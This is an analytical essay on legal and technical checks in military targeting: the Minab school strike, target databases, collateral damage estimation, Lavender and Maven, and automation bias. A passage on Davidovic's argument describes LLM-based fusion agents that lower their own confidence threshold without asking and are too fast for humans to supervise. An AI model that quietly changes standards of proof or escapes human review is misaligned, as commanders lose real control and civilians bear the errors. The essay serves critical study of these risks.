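Other intelligence suppliers set different limits. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. Colombia's president ordered a halt to intelligence sharing for as long as the strikes continued. *Letter to Director Gabbard regarding intelligence sharing* (Himes and Castro, 2025) also cites Dutch intelligence chiefs, who said they had cut back what they shared with the United States and mentioned human rights among their concerns.

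The position data for a boat was as accurate in October as in August. Only its likely use had changed, so no quality standard at the sensor could have caught the problem. The dispute was whether an armed conflict existed. The White House said that it did and that the strikes complied with the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, a legal analysis from November 2025, argues that there was no armed conflict, so human rights law applied and the strikes were unlawful killings.

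The same Just Security analysis considers how much a supplier must know before it shares responsibility. Under the general rule on state complicity, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the same obligation binds both and the helper knows the circumstances. The analysis argues that the supplier must know that the recipient intends unlawful strikes and that the intelligence will help, and that no supplier could plausibly claim ignorance after 20 such strikes and a public promise of more. Human rights law might set a lower bar, under which knowingly running the risk is enough, but the analysis treats this as unsettled. According to the analysis, diplomatic assurances probably would not reduce the legal risk enough. If that is right, Canada's condition gave it less protection than Britain's reported pause.

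### The Ramstein judgment

A German case shows how much more a court requires before it will force a government to act. In 2010 and 2011, the US Air Force told the German defence ministry that it would also use the satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base to control armed drones abroad. Germany raised no objection. In August 2012, a US drone killed relatives of several Yemeni citizens in their home village. The relatives sued in 2014 to make Germany stop the use of the base for drone missions in Yemen. In 2019, an appeal court ordered the government to satisfy itself that those missions complied with international law, but a higher court overturned the order in 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the relatives in July 2025.

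Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, set out the court's reasoning. Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, and this can extend to foreigners abroad. It becomes a specific duty to act against another state's conduct only under two conditions:

- Germany's connection to the conduct must include a specific contribution of some weight.
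- There must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules that protect life. Weighty evidence must give serious grounds to fear such violations, and a mere possibility is not enough.

When judges assess that danger, they must give significant weight to the German government's own legal view if it is defensible. The relatives' case failed on the second condition. According to DW, the court found that the United States had sufficiently considered the protection of civilians. *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the relatives, responded that nobody disputed the base's central role in the drone missions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* argues that the court failed to apply its own test properly.

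The comparison with Britain is inexact because Ramstein supplied a communications link, not intelligence, but the two cases suggest that a supplier is free to refuse support in many situations where a court would not make it refuse. Britain reportedly acted on its own view of the law, without a court ruling. German judges would require strong evidence of a systematic problem, which a single bad strike would probably not provide. Neither government needed to know about a particular strike in advance, and suppliers rarely do. Withholding support is therefore a decision about a partner or a purpose, and it belongs with governments and senior commanders because a drone operator looking at one image can't make it.

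### When less data means a worse strike

The main objection to withholding intelligence is that the partner may attack anyway, with an older picture or a rougher location. Markham and Schmitt explain why this could lead to deaths. During the war in Afghanistan, US aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses by mistake, and the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. The error was in the targeting process, which depends on intelligence. The feasibility standard may not make up for missing data. An early ICRC commentary that Sari cites would forbid an attack if there were no information at all about a military objective, but that is little help when the commander has only poor information.

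One reply, suggested by Just Security's analysis, is that if a strike is unlawful however well the crew aims it, better data simply help the attacker commit the wrong, and the supplier can avoid responsibility only by withholding the data. This is convincing for the boat strikes if the analysis is right about the law. It is much less convincing when a partner is fighting a lawful war carelessly, because an accurate location may keep a bomb from hitting the house next door.

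In that second situation, a supplier could withhold the positions of targets and still send information that gives reasons for restraint, such as the location of a new clinic or a warning that a database entry is out of date. This is probably better than sending nothing, but a partner who no longer cares about the law could use a map of where displaced families are sleeping to find them.

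## Checks at the target-nomination tool

A warning that a database entry is out of date can save lives only if someone records it in the database and the next person to use the entry has to address it. The natural place to require this is the target-nomination tool, the software in which analysts (and increasingly algorithms) build the case for attacking a person or object. Mistakes are easy to correct at this point because no aircraft has taken off. The deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war in Iran began with a mistake that a check in this tool could have caught.

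### From suspicion to validated target

Suppose an analyst suspects that a two-storey building outside a town is a militia's radio station. The analyst opens a target folder, which contains the building's coordinates, a description of its function, dated images, the reports that support the description, a note on what destroying the building would achieve, and a list of what is nearby. Under NATO's process, the folder then goes through quality control of the intelligence, a comparison with the no-strike list, and validation.

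The US military has a separate term, target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence is accurate. Validation can go wrong without it, because a lawyer who reads "militia radio station" has no independent way of knowing that the militia moved out in spring. Yet vetting is optional under US doctrine, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

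A folder can also stay in a database for years. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. The folder may then go unexamined until commanders consider a strike.

### What software can enforce

Software can easily refuse an incomplete form. It is much less useful for establishing whether what somebody typed into the form is true.

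| Step | What software can enforce | What it can only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recent image | No entry if the newest image is older than a set limit | Somebody examining the image properly |
| Second source | No entry without two reports from different collectors | Finding out whether both reports go back to one informant |
| No-strike search | A search at entry and again before release, with a block on any match | Finding protected places that nobody has listed |
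| Function | A dated description signed by a named analyst | Getting the description right |
| Objections | A hold until somebody answers an analyst's objection | Giving the objection a fair hearing |
| Validation | No release without the validating officer's decision | The legal judgment itself |

Even the rules in the middle column need careful settings. If the no-strike search covers only 10 metres around the target, it will miss a hospital whose listed coordinates mark a gate 60 metres away. If it covers 500 metres, nearly every target in a city will produce a match, and staff will learn to treat matches as routine. Storing the outline of each protected site instead of a single point would avoid much of this problem.

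The search also depends on the accuracy of the list. Wes Bryant, who headed civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP (2026) that people there knew the US no-strike list was out of date. He said that the office's work on updating it stopped when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut its staff. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that nobody has listed the place. A match doesn't prove that the place is still protected, since troops may have taken over a listed school. It should block the nomination until a person has looked into it.

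### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the country's south-east. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to fetch their children early. Some children were still waiting when the strike hit.

The counts of the dead differ:

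- Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168, as AP reports.
- Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP treats this as the total, but CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports it as 168 children plus 14 adults.
- Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026).
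- A U.S. Senate letter (2026) from 25 senators cites reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in total.

Airwars counted identified individuals, so its figure is probably the most reliable, although outside researchers could not visit the site.

Several facts about the building do not depend on anonymous officials. Satellite images from 2013 show it in the same compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2016 it had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish outlet's account of a CNN investigation. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. Reuters also found archived copies of the school's website. AP analysed satellite images and found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound.

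Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk missile, and other outlets' sources agree. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump has repeatedly cast doubt on whether the US was responsible.

Almost all public information about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. According to The Decoder's summary, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. An official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the finding did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies. The senators,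 also relying on press reports, wrote in their letter that staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

Unlike in the fuel depot example, one person had already put the crucial facts together, but that analyst apparently had no way to stop the strike. The note was only a log entry. It would have been a legality check if writing it had put the target record on hold until somebody answered the note. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards.

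### Old databases and ignored warnings

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the DIA did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts. A newer database would not have helped with Minab unless it also took in notes from tools like the one the analyst used.

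The New York Times reportedly found that the imagery was seven years old, while Harici describes records more than ten years old. Both could be right, because a record may be older than the latest picture attached to it. But a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, some three years after the fence and the separate entrance became visible in satellite imagery. If staff used that image, it may have shown both features, and a rule requiring a newer image would have addressed only part of the problem.

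Minab's record did reportedly carry a warning. CNN's sources said the database had alerts that intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the school strike. According to Harici, analysts trying to update thousands of records put moving targets and threats to US forces ahead of fixed sites, and did not get to the one beside the school.

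It is still unclear whether anyone used the optional vetting step. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but that review may not have included vetting. According to The Decoder, one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

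The Pentagon's findings might settle much of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an administrative investigation in March, which Al-Monitor (2026) noted could become the basis for disciplinary action. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper saying that the investigation was "coming to an end". In September, officials involved in it described a series of preventable failures, according to *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report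 Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published the report.

The secrecy may have slowed the correction of other records. Cohen's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the investigation, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid mistakes. As of early July, Central Command had also not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the investigation replaced that review and that the two could not run at the same time.

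### Would a hard stop have saved the school?

Unlike a warning, a hard stop holds the nomination until somebody does something specific, such as attaching a new image and confirming in writing what the building is now used for. The system used before the Minab strike had elements of both. It had an alert, and Harici reports that no target could join a strike list without a senior officer's approval. But if that approval was enough despite the alert, an old record required no more work than a recent one.

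A hard stop takes staff time, and how much depends on the size of the list. Suppose each recheck takes an analyst one hour, and 20 analysts work 10 hours a day. They can recheck 200 sites a day:

- 1,000 sites: 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 days
- 5,000 sites: 5,000 ÷ 200 = 25 days

These staffing figures are invented, but the senators' letter refers to weeks of planning before the war. With that much time, a force could probably recheck every fixed site due for attack on the first day, though perhaps not its whole database. A reviewer with an hour to study the December 2025 image should have noticed the children in the yard, but might not have, since earlier reviewers reportedly looked at the site and left the entry unchanged.

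Commanders who bypassed the warnings in a hurry might also have overridden hard stops, especially if the software let them clear hundreds at once. Requiring a separate written reason for each target would at least slow them down and leave a record of who decided what. Analysts under pressure might also renew the date on a record without properly checking it, which is worse than leaving the old date because the warning then disappears.

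A block with no override would also be a mistake. A rocket crew preparing to fire from beside a clinic may be a lawful target, and troops under attack cannot wait for a database administrator to lift the block. One workable compromise would let the responsible commander override blocks based only on the age of the information, one target at a time. If the location matches the no-strike list or an analyst's objection is unanswered, someone outside the unit requesting the strike would also have to agree.

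The case for hard stops is strongest for fixed buildings. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so a day's delay does less harm than it would with a mobile launcher, which can move and fire. Analysts reportedly left fixed buildings until last before the Iran war, which made sense if the aim was to protect US forces. Delay can matter more on the first day of a surprise attack, when it may give officers time to leave their headquarters. That is a reason to recheck the headquarters early, but a much weaker reason to attack an unchecked building on the edge of a naval base.

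### The dispute over AI

Sources still disagree about whether AI had any part in choosing the school. Cole and Wilkinson relayed the allegation that an algorithm identified it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven adopted an incorrect classification from a US database.

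Other accounts blame people. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, and that officials said new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information that a search could have found. Even Iranian business listings included the school. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role because the investigation was still open, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

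These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database listed the building as a military site long before the war, so the original error was almost certainly human. Software may still have selected the entry, ranked it highly or sped up its approval, but nobody has published evidence that settles this. Maven, which includes a language model, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A tool that draws targets from an old database will repeat its errors unless somebody also tells the tool to check other sources.

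Semafor's argument supports using AI as a check. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare each nomination with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. This would be inexpensive and would probably have flagged the Minab target. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a match with a protected site should trigger human review but not automatically exempt the site. The absence of a match should be treated as very weak evidence that a site is unprotected.

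### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza illustrates the problem of nominations arriving faster than people can examine them. The Gospel proposes mainly buildings and other structures, while Lavender, a second Israeli system, reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its targeting operation, which once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, could now produce 100 in a day. Unless the number of reviewers grows at a similar rate, each target gets less attention.

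The main account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check for junior suspects was reportedly whether the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

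The officers also said that a sample check had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, it would include about 3,700 people with no such affiliation. Commanders could therefore expect thousands of errors, and checking the person's sex would find almost none of them. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

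The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it fits the definitions in international law and complies with further restrictions in Israeli orders. It has described the Gospel as a tool that makes recommendations to a human analyst.

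The two sides disagree partly about labels, since a database that combines intelligence into a ranking can work as a nomination tool whatever its owner calls it. More importantly, they disagree about what analysts did in practice. A written duty to examine each target independently could exist alongside 20-second reviews if officers under pressure ignored it. The tool's records, which outsiders have not seen, could help settle the question by showing how long each reviewer kept a file open, which documents they looked at and how often they rejected a nomination.

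Software could easily enforce a minimum review time, but an officer can wait out a two-minute timer without reading anything. Limiting how many nominations one person may approve in a shift is probably better, because it forces the headquarters to find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

### The proxy problem

Like image-matching weapons, nomination tools rely on proxies, features that tend to go with legal status. In a guide to building such systems, cited by Abraham, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests features such as changing phones or addresses often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. They are useful only as long as they are much more common among fighters than civilians.

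War can change that quickly. Imagine 1,000 men, 50 of whom are fighters, and a rule that marks anyone who changes phones often. Before the war, 60 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians do so. Then bombing drives families from their homes, people lose or share phones, and the civilian figure rises to 40 per cent:

| | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of marked men who are fighters |
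|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 50 × 0.60 = 30 | 950 × 0.02 = 19 | 61 per cent |
| After displacement | 50 × 0.60 = 30 | 950 × 0.40 = 380 | 7 per cent |

The software is unchanged and still detects phone changes perfectly. Real systems combine many features, so they would not fail as badly as this single rule, but displacement can weaken several features at once. An accuracy test from before the war may therefore be a poor guide to a system's accuracy a month into it.

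Training examples can cause the same problem. Abraham's sources said developers had used data on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, including people the officers did not regard as militants. They also said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. If civil defence workers are labelled as fighters in the training data, the system can match that data closely and still mark people who are not lawful targets.

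The proxy at Minab was much simpler. The building stood inside what had been a military compound. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers, so their family connections could also have made the building look military. AP's reconstruction quotes a teachers' union representative saying that children are civilians whatever their families do. A folder should therefore state the legally relevant fact separately from the clues to it. It would list "inside a naval compound" as a clue to the building's function, and state the function itself as a claim that somebody can test and date, such as "navy personnel currently use this building for operations."

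Software can require both entries and never fill in the second automatically from the first. It can also look for signs of civilian use, such as a playground or a separate civilian entrance. The proxy problem would remain, because the analyst may still infer the second entry from the first, but the validating officer would at least see where the inference is.

### Cheap corrections and old files

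Fixing a mistaken entry at the nomination stage takes some staff time. Later, the same correction may require recalling an aircraft or diverting a missile, if that is possible at all. Early correction is even more valuable in a network, because many headquarters and weapons can draw on one record. If an analyst changes "naval facility" to "school" in a database that every headquarters uses, the change can protect the building from all of them, while a check on one aircraft protects it only from that aircraft. Mistakes in a shared record spread just as widely, which is a reason to put more effort into getting the record right than any single strike would seem to justify.

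The tool's main weakness is that it checks a file that may be weeks or years old by the time anyone attacks. Re-running the checks when a target leaves the database would help, particularly the no-strike search, because someone may have listed a new shelter in the meantime. But it would not show who will be near the target at impact. The tool also cannot settle proportionality, which depends on a weapon and a time of attack that planners may not yet have chosen. Targets that appear suddenly may pass through the tool in minutes, with no time to get a new satellite image.

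A check here is therefore more useful the longer the relevant fact has been true. The building in Minab had been separate from the base for about a decade, so a proper review could have caught the error at any time in those years. The families beside the fuel depot would be on the road for only a few hours, so a review of the depot's folder the week before could not have found them.

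## Checks at the command-and-control system

The command-and-control system consists of the people and software that plan strikes, assign weapons and give approval. By the time a strike reaches this system, planners have usually proposed a weapon and a time of attack. They can then estimate who will be near the target at impact, and a commander can decide whether the attack is worth the expected harm. Armed forces have traditionally made the main legal decision here. The weakness of checking here is that headquarters staff observe very little for themselves.

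### Who approves and who advises

Article 57 places its most detailed duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, as Sari notes. In most forces, these are a commander and their staff. Approval authority is the power to order a particular kind of strike, and senior commanders delegate it in steps. A battalion commander might be allowed to order mortar fire on troops in an open field but need the division's approval for a strike in a town. Orders may base the required level of approval on the type of target, the weapon or the number of civilians likely to die.

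Under Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, states must make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders. In a large operation, the adviser often works in the operations centre and can question the intelligence officer and the weapons planner before the commander decides. But the adviser only advises, so an objection only flags a concern unless it also holds the strike until the commander answers in writing or a more senior commander decides.

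Sari expects the sensors and computers on an autonomous weapon to remain far more limited than the processing capacity of a deployed headquarters. A headquarters may also be the only place where one person can review several strikes together.

### Why proportionality needs the commander's aims

Whether an attack is proportionate can depend on the commander's plan, which the drone crew may never have seen. Suppose planners expect an attack on a bridge to kill four civilians in a house at its eastern end. On Monday, an enemy armoured brigade is about to cross the bridge and cut off 3,000 of the commander's troops. By Wednesday, the brigade has crossed elsewhere, and destroying the bridge would only force a few supply lorries to take a longer route. The attack might well be proportionate on Monday and excessive on Wednesday, even though a drone would film the same bridge and house on both days.

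When Britain and several other NATO members ratified the Protocol, they declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. Someone who knows about only one part therefore can't assess that advantage. This reading also makes the advantage easier to exaggerate, because a commander could credit the destruction of a single bridge with the value of the entire campaign. The treaty limits this by counting only "concrete and direct" advantage. A headquarters could also have the commander write down the expected advantage before seeing the casualty estimate, so that the commander doesn't inflate it to justify the expected deaths.

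The commander makes the decision, but judges can review it. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, a UN tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

### Collateral damage estimation, step by step

Collateral damage estimation is the standard forecast of civilian harm. The US version is the best documented because a 2012 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff is public. The US version has five levels, and planners move to the next one only if the current level leaves too much risk.

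1. **Initial assessment.** Planners confirm that they have identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They then look for civilian or protected objects within a wide hazard radius.
2. **General assessment.** They check whether the target is large enough for a class of weapon to hit reliably, and use the hazard radius for that class.
3. **Weaponeering.** They choose a particular warhead and guidance system, which usually gives a smaller radius.
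4. **Refined assessment.** They consider how nearby buildings are constructed and whether a different fuze or direction of attack would reduce the damage.
5. **Casualty assessment.** If civilian buildings are still within the radius, they estimate how many people the attack will kill or injure.

The fifth level depends heavily on population tables. In a hypothetical case, a weapon's effects would reach 2,000 square metres of floor space in a block of flats. The table gives 10 people per 1,000 square metres by day and 40 by night, and planners assume the attack would kill or seriously injure one in four occupants.

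- By day: 2 × 10 × 0.25 = 5 casualties
- By night: 2 × 40 × 0.25 = 20 casualties

If the local commander may approve up to 10 casualties, the daytime strike stays at that level and the night strike goes to a higher headquarters. The limit determines who must review the strike, but not whether it is lawful. Five casualties could be excessive in a strike on one lorry, while 20 might not be in a strike on an air defence headquarters.

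Referring a strike to a higher authority also does not guarantee close scrutiny. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, the New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that the secretary had approved them all. Planners may have proposed only strong cases because they knew he would read them, but the record is equally consistent with him approving whatever he received.

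The instruction states that the method does not cover weapons that malfunction or miss, secondary explosions (from fuel tanks, for example), or unknown civilians passing through, such as people walking down a street. In the invented depot case, the target was full of fuel and the victims were on foot, so planners could have followed all five levels correctly and still missed most of the danger.

Even with a perfect estimate of the harm, the headquarters would still have to judge whether the target is what the folder describes, how much its destruction is worth, and whether the harm is excessive in comparison. The first is a factual question that the headquarters usually has to rely on others to answer.

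### A picture assembled by others

An analyst may be fairly sure that a building is a command post, based on one informant and an old photograph. After two or three transfers, that uncertainty is lost, and the commander sees only a symbol on a map that marks the building as a command post. At Minab, the system reportedly warned that some of its information was old, and commanders bypassed the warnings. A headquarters that receives no warning is in an even worse position to judge the target.

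Shared software can make such an error look well supported. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes Maven Smart System as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the deployed operator to the president. A common picture prevents a good deal of confusion, but if a brigade, a corps and a theatre command all approve a strike from the same screen, their three approvals rest on the same evidence. Adding a fourth approver who uses that screen won't reveal an error that isn't visible on it.

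A headquarters can test the picture only against information that isn't already in it. It can send a drone for another look, call the analyst, or ask the civilian affairs cell what is happening on the road. The approval screen should at least show the age and source of each important fact and any evidence against it.

### If software decides what the commander sees

Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that new software agents will make this problem much worse. These agents are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, uses other software and sensors, and repeats the process until it judges the goal complete. Davidovic is concerned with agents used for data fusion, which means combining reports from many sources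 into one picture.

Older fusion software follows rules that people set in advance, such as alerting an operator whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. When a commander instead tells an AI agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent decides which cameras to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to stop looking. If it has a record of tree shade changing a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a lower confidence score without asking anyone. That amounts to changing the standard of proof, which national manuals treat as a legal matter.

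Davidovic's test is whether human judgment helps explain why a particular target was hit. If a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, the prosecutor may charge an innocent person. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Similarly, on this argument, when a commander approves a strike from evidence that an agent selected, the commander makes the formal decision but does little to explain why that target was hit.

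Davidovic sees limits both in designing and testing agents beforehand and in supervising them as they work. An agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from each mission may end up doing something far from what its designers or the commander intended. It also makes too many small decisions for people to follow, so supervisors would need another AI system to monitor it. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and instead recommends better testing and fixed rules that no language model interprets. Davidovic also warns against treating a final human sign-off as a main safeguard.

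A commander's legal check can still be useful when a fusion agent selects the evidence. Commanders have never seen all the evidence, because intelligence officers have always chosen what goes into the briefing, and a tired analyst can also omit facts that would clear a target. Prosecutors face a similar problem, and many legal systems require the prosecution to disclose evidence that helps the accused. Prosecutors can also send the police back to find out more. A commander with similar powers would still have real decisions to make. A fusion agent cannot assess a bridge's military value to an operation without knowing the plan, and even if it does, the commander must decide how many civilian deaths attacking the bridge would justify.

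This reply is fairly convincing for military advantage and for the final weighing. It is weak for verification, because a commander who sees six pieces of evidence that a building is a barracks has no reason to ask about a seventh that the agent discarded. Davidovic's argument therefore supports doing more of the factual checking earlier in the kill chain and making sure the commander sees contrary evidence, but it doesn't show that the commander's approval is meaningless.

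It is unclear how much armed forces already use such agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, the paper's main example of a fusion platform, is built around a language model. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to Stanley, Pentagon staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents across all purposes by May. Some of these agents give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

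### How fast the decisions come

The 2026 war in Iran gave the first large-scale figures for AI-supported targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. In a June court filing, Stanley said US forces had used a government version of Grok, xAI's language model, to help deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that Stanley did not explain what operators used Grok for. Stanley also had a reason to stress the model's importance, because the filing supported the government's attempt to end a lawsuit over the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres.

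A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff work in parallel, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision. The weeks of planning before the war also left time to recheck old records, and probably for lawyers to review the first day's targets.

The later strikes are harder to judge because the reported totals don't show how long anyone reviewed each target. By mid-May, Stanley had reported more than 13,000 targets struck and targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds", but had not said which step now took seconds. Airwars counted 17,000 targets for the United States and Israel together over 40 days, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That averages 425 a day, and planners cannot have prepared all of those targets before the war.

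Peacetime evidence supports the same conclusion. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Maven. In exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study on the ultimate goal, which is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of 20 sharing them would have 72 seconds, though many would be minor decisions, such as moving a sensor. The comparison with Iraq is about efficiency, however, and some of the people no longer in the process might have been the ones who noticed that something was wrong.

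In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has tested software that writes the plans. The Pentagon reported that in the second experiment, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of human teams. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to write three. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable.

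Results improved in the third experiment. Nellis Air Force Base reported that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote in about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the team had seen no hallucinations (invented facts).

A viable plan may still be unlawful, however. Ohlund listed the factors behind the plans as risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. If the software also calculated civilian harm, its speed could help a commander comply with the law, because Article 57 requires a search for less harmful weapons and targets, and 300 options per problem is a thorough search. Without that calculation, a legal adviser who spent one minute on each option would need 100 hours to review the 6,000 options produced in one hour.

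### When people trust the machine too much

More time would help only if people used it to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When accurate gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, its users still followed it about 65 per cent of the time. They had the correct information in front of them throughout, which suggests that giving a commander access to the underlying data is not enough.

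A more recent paper by Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), reports two experiments. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one image from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. In the larger experiment, participants reversed their choice about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50, the level expected from guessing. They had given their own answer before hearing the robot's, so asking an approving officer to decide first may not be enough protection.

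Knowledge of AI helps prevent over-reliance on it, but perhaps not at first. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A half-day course for headquarters staff could therefore increase over-reliance.

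None of these participants were commanders with lawyers beside them, and the robot experiment was designed to make the images hard to remember. Trained officers may do better, but they also work longer hours, under orders to keep up the pace, and use software that is right often enough that they trust it.

### Fewer people to object

Five witnesses raised these concerns on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) inquiry. The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that cannot write laws. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none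 represented the Pentagon.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until governments agree on rules. A moratorium would slow targeting down, but it would be difficult to decide when AI has become the basis for a decision, since a commander may receive a human analyst's recommendation that began with a software alert.

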